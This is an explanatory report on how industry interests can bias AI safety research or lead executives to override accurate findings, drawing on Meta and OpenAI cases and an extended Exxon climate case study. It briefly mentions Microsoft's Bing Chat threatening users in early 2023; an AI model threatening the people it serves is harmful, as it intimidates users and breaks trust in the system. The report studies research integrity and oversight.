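# Capture of research findings and capture of corporate decisions at AI companies

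## The two charges against AI companies

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build the most capable artificial intelligence systems. They also employ many of the people who study the dangers of those systems, such as the risk that a model could help someone attack a power grid or that its operators could lose control of it. Outsiders can seldom repeat this work because the companies own the models and the data about how people use them. Governments and the public therefore learn about the dangers of AI largely from firms that make money by selling it.

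Critics make two charges against AI companies that are easy to confuse. The first is that researchers reach the wrong conclusions because of who pays them. The second is that researchers reach the right conclusions, but executives overrule, withhold or reword them.

A hypothetical case shows the difference. A company wants to know whether its new model can help a beginner break into a hospital's network. The researcher in charge, who owns shares in the company and has friends on the launch team, gives the model twenty minutes per attempt and no hacking tools. It fails, she reports in good faith that the risk is small, and nobody at the company knows she is wrong. In a second version, she gives the model a full day and the usual tools, it gets into the network, and she reports this in a memo. The chief executive reads the memo and launches on schedule anyway. The company announces that testing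 raised no serious concerns, which is what customers would have been told in the first version too.

### Did an accurate version exist?

In this report, "findings capture" means the failure in the first story, where an employer's or funder's interest distorts a result before the researcher reports it, so no accurate version exists inside the company. "Decision capture" means the failure in the second, where an accurate finding or warning exists inside the company and leadership overrides, withholds or rewords it. Which category a case belongs to depends on whether an accurate version of the finding existed inside the company.

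A finding is "accurate" if it was a fair reading of the evidence at the time, even if it warned of a disaster that never comes. "Existed" is harder to define, because a researcher might privately doubt her own report. If she softened the draft before anyone else saw it, leadership had nothing to override, and the case belongs with findings capture. Once a colleague or manager has read or heard the accurate version, any later softening is decision capture. The line is somewhat arbitrary, and a laboratory where people tone down their drafts because they can guess what managers want is a borderline case.

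A wrong finding can also be an ordinary mistake, with no one's interest behind it.

### From the question to the public statement

Research on a product's risks goes through roughly six steps: someone chooses a question, runs a study, interprets the results and reports them internally, then leadership makes a decision and the company makes a public statement. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) traces industry influence through similar steps, with many examples from Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram.

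Findings capture happens mainly when researchers conduct and interpret a study, and it doesn't require anyone to lie. When Twitter (now X) examined whether fact-checking notes written by users slowed the spread of misleading posts, its researchers measured the drop in sharing only from the moment a note appeared, when most of the sharing had already happened. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the researchers would have reached a very different conclusion if they had measured total sharing, before and after the note.

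Interpreting results leaves a company just as much room for bias. Scientists usually call a result significant when its p-value, the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if there were really none, falls below 0.05. Meta's researchers used a looser threshold of 0.1 in a study of the platform's benefits for well-being. In studies of possible harms around the 2020 US election, Meta and its academic partners used a stricter method, which corrects for the number of comparisons made. One of those studies found a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump after people withdrew from the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 after it, and the researchers deemed the effect not significant. It would have counted as significant under the criteria Meta used in the well-being study. Correcting for many comparisons is good practice, and these were separate studies with different designs,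 so the example is evidence of a double standard across the company's research more than of any one researcher distorting a result.

The internal report separates the two charges, because from then on an accurate version of the finding either exists or doesn't. Companies have a reason to keep that report out of writing. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes legal advice that warns firms about engineers who email a supervisor about a possible design flaw, since a court may one day read the email. If an engineer mentions the flaw in conversation instead, the managers know about it but outsiders have no record of it. If the managers then ignore her, this is decision capture, but it is very hard to prove.

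Decision capture can occur at the last two steps, the decision and the public statement. At the decision, leaders read a warning and go ahead anyway. This is not misconduct in itself, since they may have defensible reasons and must weigh costs and benefits that a researcher was never asked to consider. At the public statement, the company can suppress the finding, by keeping it from publication or stopping the study before it yields one, or reframe it, by publishing it in terms that change its meaning. The standard example of suppression from another industry is Exxon, which kept its own climate evidence of the late 1970s to itself. Bak-Coleman and colleagues note that technology companies generally bind their scientists with non-disclosure agreements and require approval before they publish, so a manager can suppress a study without giving an order, by never approving it.

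Someone might object that suppression and reframing belong with findings capture, because they leave outsiders with a biased record. Suppose a company runs ten sound studies and publishes only the three flattering ones. Anyone who reviews the literature will get the same skewed picture as if the researchers had distorted all ten. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect that something like this happened with a paper in which Facebook employees reported that banning several key accounts had reduced hate speech. They know of no published Facebook research on measures that failed, and they present as a guess their view that this was more likely the first measure to work than the first one Facebook tried.

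But the other seven studies are still in the company's files. An employee can leak them, a court can demand them, and a researcher can describe them under oath. None of that helps if nobody ran the study properly. So although the damage may look similar from outside, suppression and reframing count as decision capture.

The choice of which questions to study can involve either findings capture or decision capture. It can skew a whole body of research even when every result is correct. Sometimes the uncomfortable question never occurs to anyone, or occurs only to people without funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues use the term "industrial selection" for funding scientists whose views and methods already suit the industry and then leaving them alone. This is findings capture, because nobody in such a programme has the accurate answer. In other cases, someone inside the company has already raised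 the concern. Leaked documents show that Meta staff had worried since 2017 about children lying about their ages to use virtual-reality products. Four staff members later told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data about children using the headsets. They also alleged that Meta deleted evidence of harm; Meta says any deletions would have protected minors' privacy. If the staff are right, this is decision capture, because the company had a warning and steered research away from it.

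### Frameworks, system cards and outside evaluators

At AI companies, some of these steps have their own documents. A safety framework is a developer's published policy, meant to constrain the decision, on which model capabilities call for which safeguards or for a halt. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and risk judgements, and for most readers it is the public statement. Outside evaluators are organisations outside the company that test its models or safeguards, such as METR, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They can repeat part of the study, within whatever access they have. The company writes the framework and the system card itself, so both failures can appear in these documents.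 For example, a system card may accurately describe a weak test or misleadingly describe a strong one.

### Who makes the charges

The best-known version of the first charge is in *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), which compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Among those who had published on the ethics of AI, they could establish the funding of 33 but not of another 16. Nineteen of the 33 had received grants or awards directly from a large technology company. The number rises to 32 if it includes professors who had once worked for such a company or whose graduate studies one had helped to fund.

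These figures document ties but don't prove that the ties biased any results. Abdalla and Abdalla support the claim that money changes conclusions with evidence from other fields, where researchers have measured a funding effect, meaning that sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than independent ones do. They also say they can't show intent, because no lawsuit has forced technology companies to open their files as tobacco companies had to. They mostly studied academics who take grants, whereas the people who test new models for danger are often employees who receive their salaries and shares from the company. The pressure on these employees is presumably stronger, but the survey didn't measure it.

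Saying that AI companies behave like tobacco companies also leaves unclear which charge is meant, because the tobacco industry's conduct included examples of both. Abdalla and Abdalla report that the tobacco companies internally accepted the studies linking smoking to lung cancer. Yet in 1954, as part of a plan to sow doubt about the science, they ran a full-page advertisement in over 400 newspapers professing concern for their customers' health, which is an example of decision capture. The industry also engaged in topic selection by funding outside scientists to look into other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets.

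Casper and colleagues make the first charge about AI research as a whole. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta all ranked among the top 20 organisations by number of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine learning conference. They examined an article by seventeen researchers that called for a high standard of evidence before governments commit to strong AI policy. Five of the seventeen had business affiliations that the article did not disclose, including one who was Meta's vice president of AI research. In the same paper, Casper and colleagues make a different complaint about Microsoft, that it had something to tell and kept quiet. After its Bing Chat threatened users in early 2023, Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on what had gone wrong.

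Jan Leike gave the second charge its most quoted form. He and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, led the company's Superalignment team, which worked on preventing long-term disaster from advanced AI. Both left in May 2024. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had disagreed with the leadership about its core priorities for quite some time before reaching a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also said that his team had at times struggled to get computing power for its research. Five people familiar with the team's work supported his account when they spoke to Fortune (2024). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, answered that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match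 each new model, and that it was fine if this delayed releases (Axios, 2024, *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*).

Leike's statement describes a quarrel over priorities and resources and doesn't name a finding that executives suppressed. Part of his complaint is about topic selection, because a team without computing power leaves questions unanswered.

A month later, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven of them from OpenAI, came closer to the strict form of the charge. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how large the risks are. They added that the companies have only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments,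 and none to share it with civil society. The letter gives no example of a hidden finding, and its signatories say that confidentiality agreements stop them from voicing their concerns in public, so outsiders cannot check the claim.

Resignations of this kind have continued, and not only at OpenAI. When an Anthropic researcher quit in September 2026, warning that AI companies were gambling with people's lives, key staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed the view that the industry may be racing towards catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). In October David Robinson left OpenAI, where he had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He wrote that the company was sprinting from launch to launch without enough care (The Indian Express, *OpenAI safety employee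 quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*). OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. Robinson also warned that AI capabilities were advancing faster than researchers' understanding of how to keep AI in line with human goals. Where that is so, the company may have no accurate finding to override because researchers don't know the answer yet, and no one's interests need have distorted the research.

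### Why the difference matters

Findings capture is a reason to distrust a company's research, while decision capture is a reason to trust the research and distrust the company. If a system card rates a model's risk as low, a reader who suspects findings capture should distrust the tests behind the rating and be nearly as wary of a leaked memo by the same team. A reader who suspects decision capture should be eager to see that memo, because it may be the best evidence available. The two charges also call for different remedies, since legal protection for whistleblowers achieves little if nobody inside the company has an accurate finding to disclose.

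Critics can consistently make both charges against one company, provided they say which findings they mean. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that Meta's published research is tilted in its favour. They also cite, as evidence of harm, an internal Meta study which found that content close to eating-disorder material made up 10.5% of the feeds of teenagers with body-image problems, against 3.3% for other teenagers. Relying on that study makes sense if the tilt comes from what Meta chooses to publish, but much less sense if working for Meta spoils a researcher's judgement in general.

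Distrust of company research can also work in the companies' favour. Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's team on readiness for human-level AI, left in October 2024. Meyer (2024) reported his reasons in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*. Brundage complained that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could say in published research. He also said that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from industry, since calling a product dangerous can make it sound impressive. OpenAI offered to support his independent work with money, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

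## How to tell a biased finding from an overridden one

Outsiders can rarely search a company's files, so they usually can't check whether an accurate version of a finding existed. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as a wrong forecast or a resignation letter. A "signature" is an observation more likely under one of the two failures than the other.

A researcher's financial tie to a company is a reason to look for a problem, but it doesn't help to tell whether a finding was biased or overridden. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text. They found at least one author with an industry affiliation on 27.65% of the papers, and on more than a third of those from 2024. They count each of these as a conflict of interest, but add that people can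 have a conflict without acting on it. Every researcher at an AI company has such a conflict, including those whose work is sound.

The seven observations below do help, though none of them is proof.

| Observation | Points to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| In-house results differ from independent results on the same question, in the company's favour | Findings capture | Ordinary mistakes would favour the company only about half the time |
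| Later events contradict in-house forecasts, nearly always in the same direction | Findings capture | Honest errors fall on both sides of the truth, and a company with an accurate forecast would have had no such pattern in its files |
| Internal papers are as reassuring as public ones | Findings capture | People who knew of a danger would probably have discussed it somewhere in private |
| Internal papers contradict public statements | Decision capture | Someone inside had a different answer from the one the company gave |
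| Leaders receive a recorded warning and do the opposite | Decision capture | The finding existed, and reached them, before they decided |
| The company stops a study after an unwelcome result | Decision capture | A study already biased in the company's favour would seldom produce a result worth stopping |
| Researchers resign and complain that leaders ignored them | Decision capture | Researchers who believe their own reassuring results have no such complaint |

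A comparison of in-house and independent results works best when it includes the company's unpublished work, because selective publication alone can make sound research look biased.

### Errors in one direction

Some of the best data on one-sided forecasts come from public works. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels worth $90 billion in total. It found that 86% of the projects cost more than estimated, and that the average overrun was 28%. If the errors had come only from the difficulty of prediction, the estimates would have been too high about as often as too low. The estimates had also not become more accurate over 70 years, despite decades of spending on better data and methods.

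This pattern is very hard to explain by bad luck, but it doesn't show whether the forecasters were deceiving themselves or other people. Flyvbjerg's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018) calls self-deception optimism bias and deceiving others strategic misrepresentation, and finds strategic misrepresentation more plausible where political and organisational pressure is high. In the 2002 study, Flyvbjerg and colleagues favoured lying as the explanation because they doubted that a whole profession could stay too optimistic for 70 years without learning from its mistakes, though they didn't claim final proof. TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* reported that two academics based in Australia had written a paper attacking Flyvbjerg's research.

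One-sided errors can also arise when every forecaster is honest and unbiased. Suppose forecasters err in both directions, and governments build whichever projects look cheapest. Most of the projects built will then have estimates that were too low, and will run over budget. Similarly, Holman and Bruner conclude in *Experimentation by industrial selection* that industry funding can bias a research community without corrupting any individual, provided that scientists use a variety of methods and the system rewards merit. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from heart research, where drug companies funded and promoted only scientists whose methods tended to find drugs for irregular heartbeats safe and effective. An AI company that kept promoting the analysts with the lowest risk estimates could get the same one-sided errors. It might also never learn from them, because the analysts who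 had become more cautious wouldn't be in charge.

One-sided errors in forecasts are evidence of findings capture only if the company itself believed the forecasts. The cost estimates in the 2002 study were official figures, and some forecasters may have known more accurate ones. Exxon's internal climate forecasts were accurate, which is evidence against findings capture in that case.

Private documents are also useful because people have less motive to pretend in them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether people can take a side in public and still judge fairly in private. They put 112 volunteers into groups of four, made up of a buyer and a seller with one adviser each. Everyone read the same information about a company. The advisers gave their clients a valuation, then wrote a private one that only the experimenters saw. They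 earned extra money if the private one came close to a valuation by a panel of professors.

The professors had valued the company at $14 million. On average, the sellers' advisers privately valued it at $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million. So the advisers seem to have believed their own advice. Even those on a flat fee, who gained nothing if their client got a good price, leaned towards the client's side. Pay structure made no significant difference to the private valuations, although with only 56 advisers the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

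A safety researcher with this kind of bias would write the same reassuring conclusion in a confidential memo as in a published paper. But an unbiased researcher would also write reassuring memos if the product were safe, so the memos suggest findings capture only when there is separate evidence that the reassurance was wrong.

### The likelihood ratio

A signature's strength depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation if one explanation is true divided by its probability if the rival explanation is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) gives the rule for using it:

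odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

Political scientists apply the same rule to case studies, as in *Bayesian reasoning for qualitative replication analysis*, which takes its examples from climate politics.

Suppose that investigators with full access to a company's files would find an internal paper contradicting a public statement in 60% of cases of decision capture and 5% of cases of findings capture (these numbers are invented). The first figure isn't 100% because some executives are warned in conversation, and the second isn't zero because a paper can contradict the public statement and still misread the evidence. The likelihood ratio is 0.60 divided by 0.05, or 12. An investigator who finds such a paper, and who initially thought the two failures equally likely, should now put the odds at 12 to 1 in favour of decision capture. One who started at 4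 to 1 in favour of findings capture should now be at 3 to 1 in favour of decision capture.

If the investigators search the files and find no such paper, the ratio is 0.40 divided by 0.95, or about 0.42. That moves even odds to only about 2.4 to 1 in favour of findings capture. With these numbers, finding a contradictory paper is much stronger evidence than failing to find one.

Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies, so any ratio for a real case is a judgement. The same evidence is also easy to count twice. If a researcher writes a warning, resigns because her managers ignored it and then leaks it, three observations in the table come from a single event, and multiplying their ratios would greatly exaggerate the case. The ratio also compares only the two failures, so it can be 12 to 1 for decision capture even when the most likely explanation is an ordinary mistake.

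### Why overridden researchers are easier to find

An overridden researcher knows what she found and what her employer did with it, so she can object, resign, leak a memo or testify. A biased researcher thinks her results are right, so she usually does none of these things.

In *The bias blind spot* (2002), Lin and colleagues reported three studies showing that people see bias much more readily in others than in themselves. Some participants who had rated themselves better than average still insisted that the rating was accurate after reading how bias could have affected it. In a later survey of 661 people, only one said they were more biased than the average person, according to JBHE's *Almost Everyone Believes They Are Less Biased Than Their Peers* (2015).

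The advisers in the valuation experiment had some idea that their role had biased their private valuations, rating the bias at 4.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 10. But they badly underestimated the size of the effect. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their valuations by $0.13 million on average, but those valuations were $4.2 million below the professors'. In a further version of the experiment by Moore and colleagues, 57% of advisers bet that their valuations were within $1.5 million of the professors', and only 25% were.

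Professionals also seem to have trouble noticing their own bias. After a series of American accounting scandals, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues wrote in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them, a process they call "moral seduction". When researchers have asked forecasters why forecasts are inaccurate, the forecasters haven't named optimism bias as a main cause. Flyvbjerg's *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) suggests that this could be because the bias is unconscious. In technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found several papers whose authors disclosed industry funding and then declared no competing interests. They guess that researchers often see such ties as irrelevant to their work.

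This difference in awareness can greatly distort the public record. In an invented example, an industry has ten cases of decision capture and ten of findings capture. Overrides become public 40% of the time, because someone inside objects, but biased findings only 5%, because an outsider has to repeat the work and notice that the answer is different.

| | Decision capture | Findings capture |
|---|---:|---:|
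| Cases that occur | 10 | 10 |
| Share that becomes public | 40% | 5% |
| Expected cases on the public record | 4 | 0.5 |

Overrides and biased findings are equally common, but known cases include eight times as many overrides because overrides are detected more often. Dividing each count by its detection rate would recover the true numbers. Each known override would represent 2.5 that occurred, and each known biased finding would represent 20.

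The real detection rates are unknown, and the gap may be smaller than this. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call burying internal research perhaps the "least detectable" way for an industry to hold back evidence, since outsiders can't examine a study they don't know exists. Critics can at least examine a biased study that a company publishes and find its flaws, as they did with Twitter's study of fact-checking notes. If overrides became public only 10% of the time, the record in the example would show 1 override and 0.5 biased findings, a ratio of 2 to 1.

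I expect overrides to surface more often than biased findings, because each override has at least one witness who knows that something went wrong. But a record of eight overrides for every biased finding would also appear if overrides were eight times as common and both failures were equally easy to detect. Counting scandals therefore can't show whether overrides are more common or just more visible. Comparing findings with outside tests and checking old forecasts are more useful, because neither depends on an insider who is willing to complain.

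### Honest disagreement and hindsight

Two competent researchers may read an ambiguous test result differently. If the chief executive sides with the less worried one, the other may sincerely feel that the company overrode her. This is decision capture only if her reading was fair and the executive set it aside, rather than choosing between two fair readings.

An experiment with auditors shows how hard it is to separate bias from disagreement in a single case. Moore and colleagues gave 139 auditors from a large American accounting firm five difficult problems for which the accounting rules had no clear answer. They told half the auditors to imagine that the company had hired them, and the other half that an outside investor had. Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, against 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. The difference was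 statistically significant, even though the consent form had mentioned auditor independence and bias, which probably put the auditors on guard.

Most of the approvals would presumably have happened anyway. The likelihood ratio of an approval is 29 divided by 21, or about 1.4, so a single favourable opinion is very weak evidence that the client's interest influenced it. The bias only becomes visible across many opinions, and the same is true when executives settle disputes between researchers. Taking the cautious side about as often as the relaxed one looks like ordinary judgement, but if they decide in favour of launching nearly every time the evidence is mixed, the pattern begins to resemble the cost estimates, which were too low for 86% of the projects.

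Hindsight can also make routine warnings look damning. After a disaster, journalists and investigators look for warnings, and in a large organisation they will usually find some. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company makes 200 launches and 10 of them go badly. Its staff file a warning before half of all launches, whether or not there is much to worry about. Investigators will find warnings for 5 of the 10 bad launches, but staff also filed them for 95 of the 190 launches that went well. Warnings were equally common in both groups, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and a warning gave no information about which launches were dangerous.

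Now suppose that staff had warned about 9 of the 10 bad launches and only 19 of the 190 good ones. A warning was then nine times as likely before a bad launch (90%) as before a good one (10%), so the executives had good reason to listen. An investigator who looks only at the disasters sees 5 warnings out of 10 in the first company and 9 out of 10 in the second, and could conclude that both ignored good advice. To tell the two companies apart, she also needs the warnings that came before uneventful launches, and people seldom keep or leak those. Without them, she can check how specific a warning was. "We are moving too fast" fits almost any later accident, but a memo that describes the specific fault beforehand is much harder to explain as luck.

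People looking back also miss some cases, because no one will look for a researcher's memo if nothing bad happened. If her warning was sound and leaders ignored it, that is still decision capture.

### Self-censorship

Self-censorship is the hardest case to classify because it resembles both failures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues describe interviews that another researcher, Wachs, held with officials, consultants and planners who had worked on American public transport projects. In case after case, they told him they had to "cook" their forecasts to produce numbers that would satisfy their superiors. One planner admitted repeatedly lowering a project's cost figures and raising its passenger figures to please a local elected official.

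This looks like findings capture from the official files, which contain only the optimistic forecast. The internal version matches the public one, and the errors all go the same way. But the planner knew the numbers were wrong, as an overridden researcher would, and told an interviewer so years later. Decision capture requires that an accurate version reached someone else, so the classification depends on what the official saw. It is decision capture if the planner first showed him accurate figures and he asked for more favorable ones, and findings capture if the planner guessed what he wanted and changed the figures on his own.

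Dated drafts and comments can sometimes show whether a finding was biased or overridden, because they record whether the conclusion became milder before or after a manager read it. Interviews may also help. Flyvbjerg and colleagues proposed asking a large number of forecasters about their intentions as the next step for research on cost estimates, though they acknowledged that people who had deliberately misled the public would be unlikely to admit it.

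Researchers can also censor themselves before there is any result to soften. A researcher who expects the company's lawyers to object may never propose the study. That leaves no finding to compare with outside work and no warning on file, so all seven signatures may be absent. She may be the only person who knows about the missing study, and to reveal it she would have to admit that she kept quiet.

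## Exxon's climate models and Exxon's public statements

Exxon is the best-documented case of a company publicly disputing climate science that its own researchers had gotten right. Exxon scientists began warning executives about global warming in 1977, and their forecasts proved about as accurate as those of independent researchers. Yet ExxonMobil, formed when Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999, told the public well into the 2000s that the science was too uncertain to say whether people were causing the warming.

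### The research programme

In July 1977 James Black, an Exxon scientist, briefed the company's management committee on the greenhouse effect. He showed them an outside climate scientist's graph projecting that carbon dioxide would make the Earth hotter than it had been for at least 150,000 years. Two years later Exxon staff wrote in an internal study that, according to the most widely held theory, the current trend in fossil fuel use would cause "dramatic environmental effects before the year 2050". They added that the existing climate models were very uncertain.

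Exxon's research arm ran three major projects on carbon dioxide and climate between about 1979 and 1982. *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)* (Supran and Oreskes, 2017) traces the company's motives using its own documents. Managers thought governments might one day limit the burning of fossil fuels, and they wanted to understand the problem for their own planning. They also believed the research would let Exxon speak with authority on the subject, and a 1978 memo mentions its "great public relations value".

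Budget cuts ended the large projects in the early 1980s, but Exxon scientists kept building climate models, usually with academic co-authors, and publishing in journals. One of them, Haroon Kheshgi, joined in 1986 and co-wrote 52 of the 72 peer-reviewed papers that Supran and Oreskes examined. He also contributed to reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science.

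The internal papers became widely known in 2015. Reporters from Columbia University published their findings in the Los Angeles Times, and a second team published similar findings at Inside Climate News, a non-profit news site. ExxonMobil then put some of the documents on its website and invited people to read all of them.

### Scoring the forecasts

In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested how accurate the company's forecasts were. They searched 32 internal documents and 72 peer-reviewed publications for every forecast of global temperature that came with figures for future carbon dioxide. They found 16 forecasts, in seven internal memos and five published papers dated from 1977 to 2003. Company scientists had built or run the models behind 12 of them, and staff had taken the other four from outside research.

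For each forecast, Supran and colleagues compared predicted and observed warming from the year of publication to 2019, or to the last year of the forecast if that came sooner. They first compared warming per decade. This can be unfair to a good model, because a scientist who understands the climate but guesses wrongly about future emissions will still get the temperature wrong. So they also compared warming with forcing, which is the extra heat that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square metre:

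implied warming from doubled CO2 = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

The 3.7 is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide. For example, a model that predicts 1°C of warming from 1.85 watts of extra forcing implies 2°C of warming per doubling. Some of the models included only carbon dioxide, but the test still works because the warming from other greenhouse gases and the cooling from other sources have roughly cancelled out.

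They counted a forecast as accurate if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between prediction and observation included zero. In the first comparison, 10 of the 16 forecasts passed (63%). Some graphs contained several forecasts for different emissions levels, and if each graph or table counts only once, 10 of 12 passed (83%). The second comparison gave results between 63% and 83%.

A pass or fail is a crude measure, since a forecast with wide error bars passes more easily than a precise one. Supran and colleagues therefore calculated a skill score as well, which measures how much better a forecast did than simply assuming that the temperature would never change. The usual formula is:

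skill = 1 − (typical error of the forecast ÷ typical error of "no change")

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. In this invented example, the forecast predicts slightly too much warming.

| Years after the forecast | Observed warming | Forecast | Error of forecast | Error of "no change" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.20°C | 0.25°C | 0.05°C | 0.20°C |
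| 20 | 0.40°C | 0.50°C | 0.10°C | 0.40°C |
| 30 | 0.60°C | 0.75°C | 0.15°C | 0.60°C |

The root-mean-square error is about 0.108°C for the forecast and 0.432°C for "no change". The forecast's error is a quarter as large, so its skill score is 75%. A perfect forecast would score 100%, and one that predicted more than twice the observed warming throughout would score below zero.

The real scores are below. Those for the independent models come from a 2020 study by Zeke Hausfather and colleagues, who scored 18 academic and government forecasts published between 1970 and 2007.

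| Forecasts | Average warming per decade | Skill, warming over time | Skill, warming relative to forcing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All 16 that company scientists reported | 0.20 ± 0.04°C | 67% | 67% |
| The 12 from the company's own models | not given | 72% | 75% |
| 18 independent models | 0.19 ± 0.03°C | 69% | 69% |
| James Hansen's three, 1988 | not given | 38–66% | 28–81% |

Hansen, a NASA scientist, included three forecasts for different levels of emissions in his 1988 testimony to the US Congress. Exxon's scientists made more accurate forecasts than he did, but they were about equal to the average of 18 models, which is a fairer comparison than one man's three forecasts.

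The 16 forecasts also amount to fewer than 16 separate tests, because many came from the same model. Of the 12 in-house forecasts, one came from an Exxon planning exercise in 1981, seven from a single model that Exxon scientists and academics described in 1985, and four from a later joint model. The sample is too small to measure a slight bias but large enough to show that the company had good forecasts early. In 1982, Exxon circulated the graph from its planning exercise widely among managers in a briefing marked proprietary, and that forecast later scored 82%.

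The errors don't follow the pattern that findings capture would produce. An oil company's interests would presumably push its scientists to predict too little warming. On the first comparison, four of the six inaccurate forecasts predicted too little and two predicted too much, a nearly even split. On the second, counting each graph or table once, all three failures predicted too much. The earliest forecast, which Black showed to executives in 1977, scored below zero because it greatly overestimated the warming. The cost estimates for public works in the previous section were far more one-sided.

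Exxon's scientists also predicted when human-caused warming would first stand out from natural variation, which they could easily have gotten wrong. Their median estimate, across ten internal reports and one published paper from 1979 to 1985, was the year 2000, give or take five years. The IPCC declared in 1995 that it had detected a human influence on the climate.

### Memos, papers and advertisements

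Whether this was decision capture depends on what leaders did with the forecasts. In the 2017 study, Supran and Oreskes compared what the company told different audiences in 187 documents. These included 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of a newspaper's opinion page, which Mobil and later ExxonMobil ran in the New York Times.

Supran and Oreskes coded each document by whether it acknowledged that global warming is real and human-caused, expressed doubt about this, did both or took no position. They treated doubt about whether the world was warming as reasonable in documents up to 1990, and doubt about whether people were responsible as reasonable in documents up to 1995, because the IPCC reached those conclusions in those years. One of them coded every document. Both separately coded a random sample of 36 and agreed on the overall position of 89% of them.

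| Type of document | Number | Took a position | Of these, acknowledged human-caused warming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Internal documents | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed papers | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications, such as speeches and reports | 47 | 35 | 66% |
| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the 26 advertorials that took a position, 21 (81%) expressed only doubt. The advertorials also reached a far larger audience than the peer-reviewed papers. The newspaper had millions of readers, while half of the papers had 21 citations or fewer.

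One advertorial from 2000, "Unsettled Science", showed how sea-surface temperatures had varied naturally in the past. The data came from the oceanographer Lloyd Keigwin, who had reconstructed the temperature of the Sargasso Sea, a small part of the Atlantic. He called the company's use of his work "very misleading" and said that no responsible scientist would generalize from that region to the whole globe.

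The 80% figure for internal documents depends heavily on the rule of excusing early doubt. Without it, only 3 of 18 internal documents (17%) plainly acknowledged human-caused warming, 11 were mixed and 4 expressed only doubt. In the 1982 briefing, for instance, Exxon staff wrote that there was no unambiguous evidence yet that the Earth was warming, but their best estimate was that doubling carbon dioxide would warm it by 1.3 to 3.1°C. Both statements were fair readings of the evidence in 1982, so the rule seems reasonable. But the internal documents expressed more doubt than the 80% figure suggests. Nearly all of them also date from before 1990, whereas the advertorials ran from 1989 to 2004.

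In the late 1990s and early 2000s, Exxon's advertorials contradicted its peer-reviewed papers from the same years. Haroon Kheshgi, an Exxon scientist, helped write the IPCC's 2001 summary for policymakers, which attributed most of the warming of the previous 50 years to human activities. Four years later Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, was asked on television whether people were causing global warming and answered that "the science is not there to make that determination". Raymond's successor, Rex Tillerson, said in 2015 that nobody really knew how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450, because the models were "not that good". Exxon's own 1982 forecast had put the difference at 1.3°C.

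### ExxonMobil's replies

ExxonMobil answered the first news reports in October 2015, saying that activists had "cherry-picked" employees' statements to suggest that its researchers had reached definite conclusions decades earlier. The company said that those researchers, like scientists elsewhere, had recognised that climate science was still developing. It also said that it had done its research openly and that its scientists had produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications.

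Supran and Oreskes largely accept this as a description of the research. They concluded that the company contributed to climate science and did not suppress it. ExxonMobil called their study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said they had now admitted that their earlier allegations of hidden research were wrong. In *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), they called the allegation of hiding research a straw man, because they had set that question aside in their study and examined how the company communicated about the science.

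Reframing describes most of Exxon's conduct better than suppression, which critics commonly allege, because the company's public statements about the state of climate science contradicted its own scientists' work. The company kept its memos private, including the 1982 briefing, but its scientists were publishing similar conclusions by the mid-1980s. The forecast with the highest skill score, 99%, appeared in a 1985 report for the US Department of Energy.

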